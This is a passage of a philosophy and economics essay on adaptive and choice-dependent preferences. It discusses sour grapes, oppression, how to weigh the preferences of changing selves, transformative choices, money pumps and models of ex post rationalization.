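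Breakey also relies on Donald Bruckner's 2009 defence of adaptive preferences. Bruckner proposed that such a preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if its origin is quite bad. Breakey's example is Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and having to stop playing would be a real loss to her. The student would probably pass this test too.

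The test is unreliable because a thorough enough change in desires will also produce the endorsement. People who had taken the complacency pill would approve of their contentment, and the slave with a bias toward the actual might well approve of his slavery. Breakey expects people to endorse an adaptation only if it is accurate and well informed. He cites Epictetus's remark about girls who, from the age of fourteen, devote themselves to their appearance because men seem to value them only for pleasure. They have adapted to a mistaken view of what could make them happy, and might change their minds if they knew of better opportunities. But someone who has taken the complacency pill may be well informed and still approve of their contentment.

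### People who adapt to oppression

In the title chapter of *Sour grapes*, Elster asks why a society should be guided by what people want if their wants depend on what it lets them have. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is sure he can't have them.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have made this point about people, especially women, living in deprived or unjust conditions. If these people have adapted to their situation, their preferences may seem to be a reason to leave it as it is. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that political principles should rely on an objective list of the things people ought to be able to do and be, which they call *capabilities*.

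Nussbaum gives the example of Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad, but something women have to put up with. Breakey replies that Vasanti hates the abuse and hasn't come to prefer it, but has learned that nothing she does will help, or that her own happiness doesn't count. Miriam Teschl and Flavio Comim had earlier argued that writers on capabilities were really describing resignation. Resignation seems the right description of Vasanti's case, so a theory concerned with satisfying preferences can already condemn what happens to her. She also differs from the student, who did come to want to be where he was.

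Other people do change what they want in response to injustice. Breakey accepts that a woman in an illiberal society may reasonably come to prefer a life without paid work. But he thinks she becomes irrational if she concludes that such work is wrong for all women whatever their circumstances, including her daughters. The student would make a similar mistake if he told his younger cousins not to bother applying to Pomona.

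A further question is how good this woman's life is. Holton reports Elster's view that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however good he was at making the best of things. A theory based on preferences can often support the same conclusion about her. If her present life satisfies her to degree 6, and a freer life would have satisfied her to degree 9, then by Bricker's method of comparison the restrictions have made her worse off by 3, even if she never misses what she lost. On such a theory, she is no worse off only if she has adapted so completely that more freedom would not have satisfied her any better. Her upbringing would then have had the same effect as a complacency pill. Anyone who thinks the restrictions still harm her in that case needs some standard of what is good for her besides her preferences, such as a list of capabilities.

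Even then, the adaptation itself may not be the problem. Nussbaum mentions that children who wish they could fly eventually adapt to the fact that they can't, and are better off for it. A preference for being subordinate would be just as troubling in someone who had always had it, without any adaptation. Breakey suggests that the limits of adaptation may be evidence of what people need. People adjust to many hardships, but they tend to become passive and unhappy when they have almost no control over their lives, which may be a sign that everyone needs some control. If people do adapt to lacking something, that is weaker evidence that they don't need it, because they may also adapt to things that harm them.

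The woman's reason for adapting is that she can't change the restrictions. Legislators can, so they can't use the same reason to justify keeping the restrictions. Breakey therefore thinks that others should respect her adapted preferences when they need her consent to something that affects her, but should not rely on those preferences to decide what opportunities other women will have. Her own reason may also be weaker than it looks, because a large number of discontented women might be able to change the law even though she can't do it alone. Each of them may be happier if she adapts, whatever the others do, yet they may all end up worse off than if none of them had adapted.

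## Which preferences should judge a choice that changes them

The student became fond of WashU when he no longer had a choice about going there. Someone who can still choose, and who expects the choice to change what she wants, has a harder problem. Which option is better for her seems to depend on her preferences, which will themselves depend on the option she takes.

Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) gives two examples. In one, a philosopher can take a job at Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler, and he will come to prefer whichever life he leads. This is a *self-reinforcing choice*. In the other, a single person is deciding whether to marry. If she marries, she will develop perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that hers falls short, and wish she were single. If she stays single, she will be less demanding and wish she were married.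 This is a *self-frustrating choice*, because she will prefer the option she didn't take.

Marriage could be a choice of either kind. Suppose a woman would rate the two lives as follows, where any positive number means that she likes the life:

| | Marriage | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing case, if she marries | 8 | 3 |
| Self-reinforcing case, if she stays single | 2 | 6 |
| Self-frustrating case, if she marries | 4 | 7 |
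| Self-frustrating case, if she stays single | 9 | 5 |

### Judging by present preferences

Suppose she is single now and that staying single would not change her preferences. If she goes by her present preferences, she should stay single in the self-reinforcing case, by 6 to 2, and marry in the self-frustrating case, by 9 to 5. Strohmaier and Messerli attribute to Yoaav Isaacs the view that people should maximize expected value by their present preferences, even if they know these will change. One argument for this view is that practical rationality is about finding means to one's ends, and she doesn't yet have the ends that marriage would give her.

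In the self-frustrating case, this advice leads her into a marriage she will regret. Defenders of Isaacs's view can reply that if she cares about her future happiness, her present preferences already take it into account. Once she learns that marriage would disappoint her, she may stop rating it at 9, and counting the disappointment separately would count it twice.

Bykvist thinks this reply works if her wish to marry is conditional on its own persistence, like the wish for dessert in Bricker's example. But someone who believes marriage is sacred may want to be married whether or not she will enjoy it. People can also object to their own future preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine Luke, who knows he will one day want to retire and go fishing. He values his working life and resents this prospect so much that he saves less money to make sure he can't retire. Luke is doing what he now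 prefers, but he hardly seems prudent.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people facing such choices should ask which preferences they would prefer to have. This question might help a drug addict who wishes he didn't want drugs. But preferences about preferences can change too. A woman might now hate the idea of becoming someone who enjoys married life, but be glad of the change once she is married.

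### Judging each life by the person who would live it

She could instead go by the preferences she will actually have after choosing. But in the self-reinforcing case, whichever she chose, marriage or single life, would then be better, so she would have to know what she was going to choose before she could work out what to choose. In the self-frustrating case, either choice would be wrong because she would then prefer the option she had rejected.

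Bykvist avoids this by judging each life only by the preferences she would have while living it. In the self-reinforcing case, she would rate marriage at 8 if she married and single life at 6 if she stayed single, so marriage is better for her. In the self-frustrating case, she would rate marriage at 4 if she married and single life at 5 if she stayed single, so single life is better. In both cases, judging by her present preferences gave the opposite result. Bricker used a similar method to compare a philosopher's life in Wyoming with a cab driver's in New York.

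On this view, how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to how good that life would be for you. Bykvist had already defended this claim in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, as a principle about what people prudentially ought to do. So in the self-frustrating case, the woman would rate marriage a 9 if she stayed single, but that rating is irrelevant to how good marriage would be for her.

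It follows that a life can be worse for someone even if she would prefer it whichever life she chose. Suppose that if the woman stayed single, she would rate single life at 0, meaning she would be indifferent to it, and marriage at −2. If she married, she would rate marriage at 6 and single life at 8. She would prefer single life either way. Bykvist still thinks marriage is better for her, because she would like her life if she married and be indifferent to it if she stayed single.

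On one principle, a life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. This principle can rank lives in a circle, which is a worse problem than seeming to give her preferences too little weight. Suppose she can lead life A, B or C. From best to worst, she would rank them C, A, B if she led A; A, B, C if she led B; and B, C, A if she led C. She would prefer A to B whichever of those two she led, so the principle implies that A is better than B. By the same reasoning, it implies that B is better than C and that C is better than A.

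Bykvist argues against counting regret separately against a life, because each rating already covers the life as a whole. In the self-frustrating case, the married woman rates single life 3 points above her own, and the single woman rates marriage 4 points above hers. Subtracting these amounts would leave each life with a score of 1, so neither would be better. But if regret spoils the marriage, the married woman's rating of 4 already reflects that.

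A more serious difficulty is that Bykvist has to compare how strongly different possible selves feel. The married woman's ratings of 8 and 3 show that she prefers marriage, but ratings of 4 and 1.5 would show the same preference, and with those, single life would be rated higher, 6 to 4. Her preferences in each life don't settle which scale is right. Bykvist answers that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. Some cases don't need a common scale, because a life someone likes is better for her than one she dislikes. But the marriage cases do need one, since all the ratings are positive. Someone who judges only by her present preferences avoids this problem.

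### Preferences at different times in one life

Bykvist's argument assumed for simplicity that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any life she might lead. But if the woman marries, she will have spent part of her life single, with different preferences. *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (Bykvist 2022) considers people whose attitudes change as they age. Suppose that when someone is young, she rates her adventurous youth at 4 and her quiet old age at 1, but when she is old, she rates her youth at 1 and her old age at 2. Bykvist thinks that how good a period is for her depends only on her attitudes during that period, so her youth (4) was better for her than her old age (2).

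A person's attitudes to other periods of her life can still affect how good her life is as a whole. Someone who had a miserable childhood and always longed for a better life may finally get one. This doesn't make her childhood any less miserable, but Bykvist thinks it makes her whole life better. Similarly, a woman who has always wanted to marry might have a better life overall if she did, even if no single year of it were better. In the self-frustrating case this could be enough to favour marriage, since single life is better by only 1. Bykvist doesn't say how much weight such wishes should have.

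Marina Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that these attitudes affect how well off people are at particular times too. Suppose someone has a watch when she is young but loses it, and receives a ring when she is old. In her youth she rates the watch at 10 and the ring at −5. The −5 could mean only that she wouldn't want a ring now, which doesn't affect her because she doesn't have one. But it could also mean that, while young, she minds that she will own a ring later. Moreno thinks it would then be arbitrary to ignore that attitude when judging how well off she is in her youth. According to Moreno, Bykvist's view seems right because people's attitudes to other times of life are often of the first kind. A young man who likes grapes doesn't usually care whether he will have any when he is old and no longer likes them.

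Moreno concludes that we should ask both how well off someone is during a period of her life and how good that period is for her. The first depends on all the attitudes she has at the time, including those to other periods, and the second on all the attitudes she ever has to that period. Suppose she rates the watch at −3 and the ring at 7 when she is old. Adding her youthful ratings gives 10 − 5 = 5 for how well off she is in her youth, while adding her ratings of the watch at both ages gives 10 − 3 = 7 for how good owning it is for her.

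Bykvist objected to adding up attitudes in this way. Suppose someone rates her youth at −2 and her old age at 2 when she is young, and at −4 and 4 when she is old. The ratings she gives at each age add up to 0, so she would be no better off in old age than in youth, although her life has surely improved. Moreno accepts that she may be no better off. Perhaps hope made her youth worth living, and memories of her early struggles later spoiled a good time. But she feels the hope and the painful memories at the time, so Bykvist can count them too if she cares about how she feels. The two views differ about wishes that come true, or fail to, without affecting how anyone feels. It is hard to believe that a girl is better off at fifteen because such a wish will come true when she is fifty.

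Even so, Moreno's distinction is useful for the marriage cases. If the single woman rates marriage at 2 because she would hate to be married as she is now, her rating barely applies to a marriage that would change her. But she may also dislike the idea of becoming someone content to be married. That preference is about her own future, like Faith's wish to be an astronaut, and she has some reason to take it into account.

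### Combining past, present and future selves

There may be no neutral way to say which of these preferences is right, even though the woman still has to decide whether to marry. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from the standpoint of one time in her life and good for her from the standpoint of another.

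The philosopher Richard Pettigrew began working on this problem while deciding whether to adopt a child. He explains in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) that he came to think of a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions for all of them, like an official who will later have to step down. Future selves have to live with the results, so they should have some say, although the present self may give itself more. Past selves may also deserve a say if their sacrifices put the person where she is now.

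Leave past selves aside for the moment, and let *w* be the weight on the woman's present preferences and 1 − *w* the weight on those she will have later. In the self-reinforcing case, marrying is worth

2w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 6w,

and staying single is worth 6 whatever the weights, because her preferences wouldn't change. In the self-frustrating case, marrying is worth 4 + 5*w* and staying single is worth 5. What she should do therefore depends on *w*:

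| Weight on present preferences | Self-reinforcing case | Self-frustrating case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay single, 6 to 2 | Marry, 9 to 5 |
| 1/2 | Stay single, 6 to 5 | Marry, 6.5 to 5 |
| 1/4 | Marry, 6.5 to 6 | Marry, 5.25 to 5 |
| 0 | Marry, 8 to 6 | Stay single, 5 to 4 |

A weight of 1 gives Isaacs's answers, and a weight of 0 gives those of Bykvist's original theory. The calculation resembles the economic model that weighs present outlooks against future ones, but Pettigrew's version can also include past ones. Suppose the woman worked hard in her twenties to be able to start a family, and at that time rated marriage at 9 and single life at 1. If her past self has a weight of 0.2 and her other two selves have 0.4 each, then in the self-reinforcing case she should marry, because marriage scores 5.8 and single life scores 5. If her past self were left out and the other two were weighted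 equally, she should stay single.

Pettigrew thinks selves should generally have more weight the more closely they are connected to the present self through shared memories, beliefs and values. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a student who despises people who care about money but expects to become one of them. If she studied business instead of art for the sake of that future self, she would feel alienated from her own decision. This concern seems reasonable, but weighting selves by their connection to the present self means that later preferences count for less the more a choice changes them. The theory then favours present preferences in the cases where it is hardest to know whether to trust them.

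Strohmaier and Messerli also doubt that the weights are definite enough to settle many choices. Some of the reasons for the weights, such as gratitude to one's past self, seem to be moral considerations that a theory of practical rationality doesn't usually include. Pettigrew accepts that there is a good deal of leeway. Like Bykvist, he has to compare the strength of different selves' preferences, but he thinks this is easier within one life than between people, because someone's later self knows a lot about her earlier selves.

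### Preferences that are hard to foresee

So far the woman has known how she would rate each life. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices people can't know this. Paul's main example is having a first child, which can change what people care about most and which they can't properly imagine beforehand. Someone who can't tell how good parenthood would be for her can't work out its expected value, and Paul thinks statistics about other parents are too coarse to solve this problem. Paul suggests that people decide instead by whether they want to discover what the new life, and their new self, would be like.

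Strohmaier and Messerli find this hard to reconcile with Paul's view that such choices should be authentic, which requires people to be able to imagine what they are choosing. They also report Pettigrew's alternative, which is to treat the value of parenthood as one more thing the person is uncertain about. If 40% of parents like her rate having children at 2 and 60% rate it at 4, its expected value is

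0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2.

The single woman could do the same. Suppose she would rate marriage at either 8 or 4, and single life at 6. If she judges each life by how she would rate it while living it, she should marry if the chance of an 8 is above one half. To estimate that chance, she needs to know how marriage has turned out for people like her, but she doesn't need to imagine being married. Imagination may be a poor guide to ordinary choices too. Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their future happiness about as often for ordinary experiences as for transformative ones.

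Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, also thinks that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rely on what others tell her. Harman considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they will think of how glad they are that their children exist. Parents may be right to be glad of this even if having children was not a good choice.

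People can also be wrong about how much an option appeals to them now. Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, describes Chad, who has to choose between his marriage and a new relationship. He cherishes his marriage when he thinks about it on its own. But whenever he compares the two, he prefers the new relationship, because it seems endearingly quirky next to his mundane marriage. He ends his marriage, and the new relationship immediately loses its appeal without the contrast.

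Jian relies on psychological evidence that people judge a thing's features differently depending on what they compare it with. For example, someone who wants an expensive car as a status symbol may think a Jaguar is expensive enough when the alternative is a very cheap Kia, but not when he considers the Jaguar alone. Chad's choice similarly removes the contrast that made the relationship attractive. Theories of rational choice usually start from comparisons between options, so they seem to imply that Chad should leave, although he would have done better to consider each option separately.

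If Chad had foreseen his disappointment, he could have compared a marriage he cherished with a relationship he would stop enjoying, and his present preferences would probably have favoured the marriage. Jian's problem arises because he doesn't foresee the disappointment. It also depends on him no longer thinking about his marriage once he can't return to it. If he kept comparing his new life with his old one, he might stay pleased with the change. He might also come to like the relationship more *because* he had chosen it, which would at least partly make up for the lost contrast.

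### Being glad afterwards

People often defend a choice by saying they will be glad they made it. This reasoning seems sensible in a case from Harman's (2009) *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, where she decided to work on a paper instead of going to a movie because she would be glad the next day that she had. But a fourteen-year-old girl could use the same reasoning to conclude that she should have a baby now, since she would love the child and wouldn't wish she had waited.

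Harman agrees that gladness is no guide when it is unreasonable or comes from misleading evidence, as it might if someone took a drug that made her happy with terrible decisions. But it would be perfectly reasonable for the girl, as a mother, to be glad that her child exists. She would also be glad if she waited, so the reasoning implies both that she should have a baby now and that she shouldn't. It must therefore be mistaken in at least one of the two cases.

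The self-reinforcing marriage case has the same structure. The woman will be glad of her choice whether or not she marries, so she can't decide by asking whether she will be glad. Asking which choice would make her gladder doesn't help either, because, like Bricker's willing slave, she could become gladder of her choice just by thinking less of the alternative.

Dana Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) retells a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family. When he was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and the clown blessed his father for it. His approval doesn't seem to justify what his father did. If his father had left his legs alone, he would presumably have been glad of that instead. Howard concludes that later attitudes can help to justify a decision made for someone else only if we also consider the attitudes that would follow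 from the alternatives.

Gladness is more informative when only one option would produce it. If Harman would have been glad she worked on the paper but sorry she went to the movie, that was a good sign that she should work. Even then, Howard points out, her future gladness wasn't what made it right to work. She had other reasons, such as a deadline, and expecting to be glad helped her see how much they mattered.

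The student would probably have been relieved wherever he went, so his relief in May isn't informative in this way. In the self-reinforcing case, the woman who stays single may be glad of it for the rest of her life, even though she would have been better off married, by 8 to 6 in Bykvist's comparison.

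## Can an agent with choice-dependent preferences be exploited?

Someone whose choices change her preferences has trouble deciding which preferences to go by. Dorst expects economists to raise a different worry, that a trader who could predict the changes could take her money. He mentioned this objection in his essay without an example, and when a reader asked for one, he found it surprisingly hard to construct.

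### How a money pump works

A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent with a sure loss, even though she is willing to make each trade at the time. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955. A professor is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, she prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship. A corrupt dean charges her $20 for each swap, and after three swaps she has her original offer and $60 less.

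If the professor had known about the later offers, she would have stopped after the first swap. But the dean can rearrange his offers so that foresight doesn't help. He first offers to let her keep the full professorship and make no more offers if she pays him $20. If she refuses, he will offer the associate professorship, and if she refuses that, the assistant professorship. She knows she would accept the last offer, so she would accept the second to avoid that outcome. But she would rather pay $20 and keep the full professorship than accept the second offer, so she pays immediately, even though she could have kept the post for free by refusing all three offers.

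Gustafsson concludes that the professor's preferences are irrational. This doesn't by itself count against changing one's preferences, because the professor's stay the same throughout, and Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in revising them. He contrasts his cases with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two rational players reach a result that both like less than another they could have reached together. This can happen because the players want different things, and a person's earlier and later selves may also want different things.

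A version of Derek Parfit's story about a young Russian nobleman shows how someone whose preferences change can knowingly lose money. The nobleman will inherit $100,000 at sixty. He is a fervent leftist and can sign a contract now that will give half of it to left-wing causes, but he knows that by sixty he will be an equally fervent rightist and will give the other half to the right. The gifts will cancel out, and at both ages he would rather give nothing than make both. Yet at each age he prefers to make the gift that fits his politics then, whatever he does at the other age, so he loses the whole $100,000. However, his change of politics doesn't depend on what he chooses. If signing the contract made him a leftist for life, he would keep the second $50,000 instead of giving it to the right.

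### Selling and buying back

Dorst's first attempt at a money pump used a preference change that doesn't depend on the agent's choices. Suppose someone values her toaster at $1 today but will predictably value it at $2 next month. She sells it for $1 today and buys it back for $2 next month, so she ends up with the same toaster and $1 less.

Dorst noticed that this seems to be just the case where she wouldn't rationalize in the required direction. She chose to part with the toaster, so if she fits her preferences to her choice, she will want it less next month. Let *h* be what the toaster is worth to her after she has chosen to have it, and *g* what it is worth after she has chosen to give it up. She won't sell it for less than *h* or buy it back for more than *g*, so the most a trader can make is

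g − h.

If her choices are self-reinforcing, *h* is greater than *g* and the trader loses money. With *h* at $3 and *g* at $1, he would have to pay her at least $3 for a toaster that he could sell back to her for no more than $1. But he can exploit someone whose choices are self-frustrating, who always wants what she has just given up. If *h* is $1 and *g* is $2, he can take $1 from her every time he buys the toaster and sells it back.

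The economist von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, gives a more general result for people whose preferences depend on what they have consumed. Under certain conditions, if they tend to stay with what they have, a chain of swaps that each look like an improvement can't lead back to the start. His simplest proof assumes that people value a thing most when they have it and have adjusted to it. Write U<sub>x</sub>(y) for the value of *y* to someone who has *x*. If she swaps *x* for *y* and then *y* for *z*, it follows that

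U<sub>x</sub>(x) < U<sub>x</sub>(y) ≤ U<sub>y</sub>(y) < U<sub>y</sub>(z) ≤ U<sub>z</sub>(z).

What she has is worth more to her after every swap, so she can't have returned to *x*.

The assumption matters, as von Weizsäcker shows with an example of three options. Put in terms of appliances, it looks like this:

| She has | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Toaster | Coffee-maker, toaster, blender |
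| Coffee-maker | Blender, coffee-maker, toaster |
| Blender | Toaster, blender, coffee-maker |

After each swap she still prefers the new item to the one she gave up, so in that sense she stands by her choices. But she will pay to swap the toaster for the coffee-maker, the coffee-maker for the blender, and the blender for the toaster. By the proof above, at least one item must be worth less to her once she has it than it was just before she got it, which is the opposite of coming to value what she chose.

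People can also end up with an outcome they originally didn't want without their choices forming a cycle. Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, objects to von Weizsäcker's further assumption that people want to follow any path on which each step looks like an improvement, and mentions drinking and smoking as examples. A man may prefer an occasional drink to none, and none to heavy drinking. If occasional drinking gives him a taste for more, he may become a heavy drinker through steps he welcomed, although he would have refused heavy drinking at the outset. A brewer could profit from this without selling him back anything he had owned.

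### The delayed sale

The reader then found a money pump that seems to work against someone who grows attached to her purchases. She buys a toaster for $1. The trader immediately offers to buy it for $2 and collect it a month later. She agrees because it isn't yet worth $2 to her. By the end of the month she values it at slightly more than $3, so she pays $3 to get it back.

| | Agrees to sell | Keeps the toaster |
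|---|---|---|
| Buys the toaster | −$1 | −$1 |
| Sells it | +$2 | – |
| Buys it back | −$3 | – |
| Total | −$2 | −$1 |

She has the toaster either way, so the deal has cost her $1. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economic model of people whose preferences may change, suggests that whether to judge the result by the original or the later preferences depends on why they changed. The original ones seem right if someone gave in to temptation, and the later ones if illness or parenthood changed their circumstances. The reason doesn't matter here, because having the toaster and $1 less is worse by both sets of preferences.

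Dorst accepted the example, but it depends on *why* she becomes attached. She has to grow fonder of the toaster because it is in her kitchen, even though her latest choice was to sell it. If she rationalized that choice instead, she might spend the month noticing how much space it took up, then hand it over gladly and keep her $1 profit. Suppose the toaster is worth $1.50 to her when she agrees to the sale, having it for a month adds *p*, and having agreed to sell it subtracts *r*. The trader makes money only if she will pay more than the $2 he gave her, so he needs

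1.50 + p − r > 2.

That is, *p* must exceed *r* by more than 50 cents. The high prices that people ask for objects they received at random suggest that *p* is positive. But if people rationalize what they feel stuck with, as Laurin suggested, a binding agreement to sell could make *r* large too.

The trader also has to predict her attachment better than she does. Gustafsson requires the victim of a money pump to know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you needn't be irrational. If she did know, she could reason backwards from the end of the month and see that agreeing to the sale would leave her with the same toaster and $1 less. She would then refuse, or ask for more than $3. The reader similarly said that her mistake is failing to anticipate the change.

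### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A *naive chooser* picks the plan that looks best now without considering whether she will stick to it. A *sophisticated chooser* predicts what she will do later and plans around it. Gustafsson traces sophisticated choice partly to the economist Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s, and its name to later papers by Robert Pollak and Peter Hammond.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, illustrates the difference with social media. At 1:00 he would like to log on for five minutes, but he knows that once he has logged on he will want to stay for thirty:

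| Time | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00, before logging on | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |
| 1:05, if logged on | Thirty minutes | Five minutes | None |
| 1:31, after logging off | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |

If he is naive, he logs on for five minutes and stays for thirty, which is the worst result by his preferences both before and after. If he is sophisticated, he doesn't log on at all. This is better, but he misses the five minutes he wanted. He could also install an app at 12:59 that will log him off, if it doesn't cost too much.

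The delayed sale has a similar structure. When the trader makes his offer, the woman would most like to sell the toaster for good, next to keep it, and least to sell it and buy it back. If she is sophisticated, she keeps it because she foresees that she would buy it back. Selling it for good would give her $2 for something worth $1.50 to her, so she would pay up to 50 cents for a contract that stopped her from buying it back. Foresight keeps her from losing money to the trader, but she might still pay someone else for such a contract, even though she could get the same result for free by not buying the toaster back.

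Edward McClennen proposed that people could instead be *resolute*, adopting the best plan and carrying it out even if they would otherwise prefer to abandon it. Pettigrew would then log on and log off after five minutes. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes McClennen's description of this as a "cooperative arrangement" between present and future selves, but questions whether it is psychologically feasible. Pettigrew objects that resoluteness seems to rule out ever forming new preferences and acting on them. A woman who resolved at twenty never to marry would have to turn down someone she loved at thirty, and it isn't clear why her younger self should have so much authority.

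*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six ways of being resolute and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. In the simplest, people act against what they prefer all things considered, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. Another closely resembles preference rationalization: the agent adopts a plan and changes her preferences so that she will want to carry it out, as when the woman decides to sell the toaster and then loses interest in it. Gustafsson replies that if she needs new preferences to avoid exploitation, her old ones still seem irrational. This reply is good against the professor, whose preferences were circular to begin with, but less convincing against someone whose preferences make sense at any given time and only need to change with her choices.

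An agent can also lose money by failing to rationalize. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody 2019) gives the example of a game-show contestant choosing between two boxes, one with a beach holiday and the other with a skiing holiday. Before choosing, she must put a $50 voucher in one of the boxes. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher there, but then changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher, when she could have had both. Both decisions may have been reasonable, since putting the voucher with the beach holiday made sense as long as the chance of her changing her mind was no more than one half.

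The sequence still looks foolish, and Doody suggests this is because people want to tell plausible and flattering stories about themselves. If the contestant had taken the beach holiday, she could have passed for someone who knows what she wants. Someone who loses the voucher because of a die roll just seems unlucky. If the contestant had come to like the beach more because she had put the voucher there, she would have ended up with both the holiday and the voucher.

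### Whether it matters that exploiters are rare

Dorst's first reply to economists was "So what?" He is extremely confident that nobody is waiting to money-pump him, but he is certain to get the toaster and will enjoy it more if he learns to like it. On this expected-value argument, the extra enjoyment outweighs a tiny chance of losing a few dollars.

Economic theory gives him some support. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, even if her preferences are unusual, although a monopolist could exploit her. In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only if people mispredict their own behaviour. But the 2007 result assumes *time-separable* preferences, which excludes preferences that depend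 on past consumption. Competition may also do little for someone attached to a particular object. Other shops will sell the woman an identical toaster for $1, but only the trader can sell her back the one she owned.

Real traders can also profit from attachment in simpler ways. A shop that lets customers try a sofa at home will sell more sofas if customers get used to having one. These customers don't necessarily suffer a sure loss, since they may be glad they bought the sofa, but they may pay more than they would have in the showroom.

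The rarity of exploiters doesn't answer Gustafsson's argument. He thinks a money pump reveals a defect in someone's preferences even if nobody ever uses it, and however small the loss. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, though, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz questions whether being exploitable has to be proof of irrationality. He presents a pump that works against people who use foresight, but only if the exploiter is persistent. Dorst's reply is enough if the question is whether rationalizing is worth the risk, but he needs another to show that someone who rationalizes is coherent.

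### "A toaster gladly owned"

Dorst gives such a reply in his footnote about toasters. If "a toaster gladly owned" and "a toaster grudgingly owned" are different options, the woman's preferences may never have changed.

She still loses a dollar in the delayed sale, because she pays $3 for what she sold for $2. On the new description, she sold a toaster that she would later be glad to own, but set the price as if she would hardly care about it. She therefore forecast her own attitude badly, but her preferences were consistent.

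But the professor can defend herself in the same way, by saying that "a full professorship after trying the other two contracts" is a different option from "a full professorship", and that the difference is worth more than $60 to her. A contributor to an online discussion, *a confusion about preference orderings*, even accepts that someone who pays to go from A to B to C and back to A forever can be rational, provided that her preferences are about whole histories of the world and she likes that history. Gustafsson points out that if there are no limits on how finely we may divide outcomes, any sequence of choices is compatible with rationality. In that case, the coherence of the student's change of heart does not count in his favor.

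Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. Dorst's two toasters count as different outcomes, because it is reasonable to care whether you enjoy having something. But Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care for its own sake about whether one has been money-pumped, so "keeping the contract without having been pumped" doesn't count as a separate outcome. The professor's tour of the contracts probably doesn't either, unless she enjoys visiting the dean. The proposal seems sensible, but it relies on judgements about what people may reasonably care about, so anyone who disagrees with those judgements will also disagree about who is coherent. Gustafsson acknowledges that relying on them goes beyond a purely formal theory.

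We can also check whether the supposed preference affects other decisions. Dorst was willing to sit through a soundtrack to enjoy a musical more, which is good evidence that he distinguished between enjoying a musical and enduring it. If the professor really wanted the tour, she would happily pay $60 for it after the dean explained what she was buying.

Redescription is less convincing when people change what they care about. Someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along. But Pettigrew can't find a similar constant want in someone deciding whether to adopt a child, who prefers his present life now but would prefer being a parent after adopting. If the student has come to care about being near his brother for its own sake, "WashU, gladly" may also describe something he didn't value before.

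## Economic models of agents who fit their preferences to their choices

Economists can study a change like the student's without finding an underlying preference that stays constant. They write down a rule for how people's past actions change their preferences, then work out what someone who followed the rule would choose. If real people choose in the same way, the rule describes a pattern in their behaviour. That behaviour may still be bad for them or mistaken, and several of these models precisely describe people making mistakes.

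### The basketball ticket

*A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2022) models people who adjust their preferences to justify choices that turned out badly. Its main example comes from the economist Richard Thaler. Bob buys a $100 ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away. On the day of the game it snows heavily, but he drives there anyway, although he would have stayed home if the ticket had been free. The $100 is a *sunk cost*, meaning he can't get it back whatever he does, so standard economic theory implies that it shouldn't affect his decision.

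In the theory, a person takes a first action *a*<sub>1</sub>, learns the state of the world *s* (here, the weather), and then takes a second action *a*<sub>2</sub>. The function *u* gives his real utility from all this. He also has a set of *rationales*, which are utility functions he could adopt to justify what he did, and *u* is one of them. He picks his second action and a rationale *v* together, so as to maximize

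(1 − γ) × u(a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, s) + γ × [v(a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, s) − v*],

where *v** is the most he could have achieved by the standard of *v* if he had known the state from the start. The part in square brackets is never above zero. It equals zero when, according to the rationale he has adopted, he did the best thing at both stages. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight he puts on being able to think so.

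Suppose the game is really worth $180 to Bob, and driving through a snowstorm is as bad as losing $200. He can persuade himself that the game is worth any amount from $0 to $400, but he can't change his mind about the snow or the money. If he stays home, he loses the $100 he paid for the ticket, and by any of his rationales he could have done at least $100 better, for instance by never buying it. If he goes, his real utility is 180 − 200 − 100 = −120. But if he decides that the game is worth $300 or more, then by that rationale buying the ticket and driving through the snow was the best thing he could have done.

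| | Real utility | Shortfall by the most helpful rationale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | −100 | −100 | −100 |
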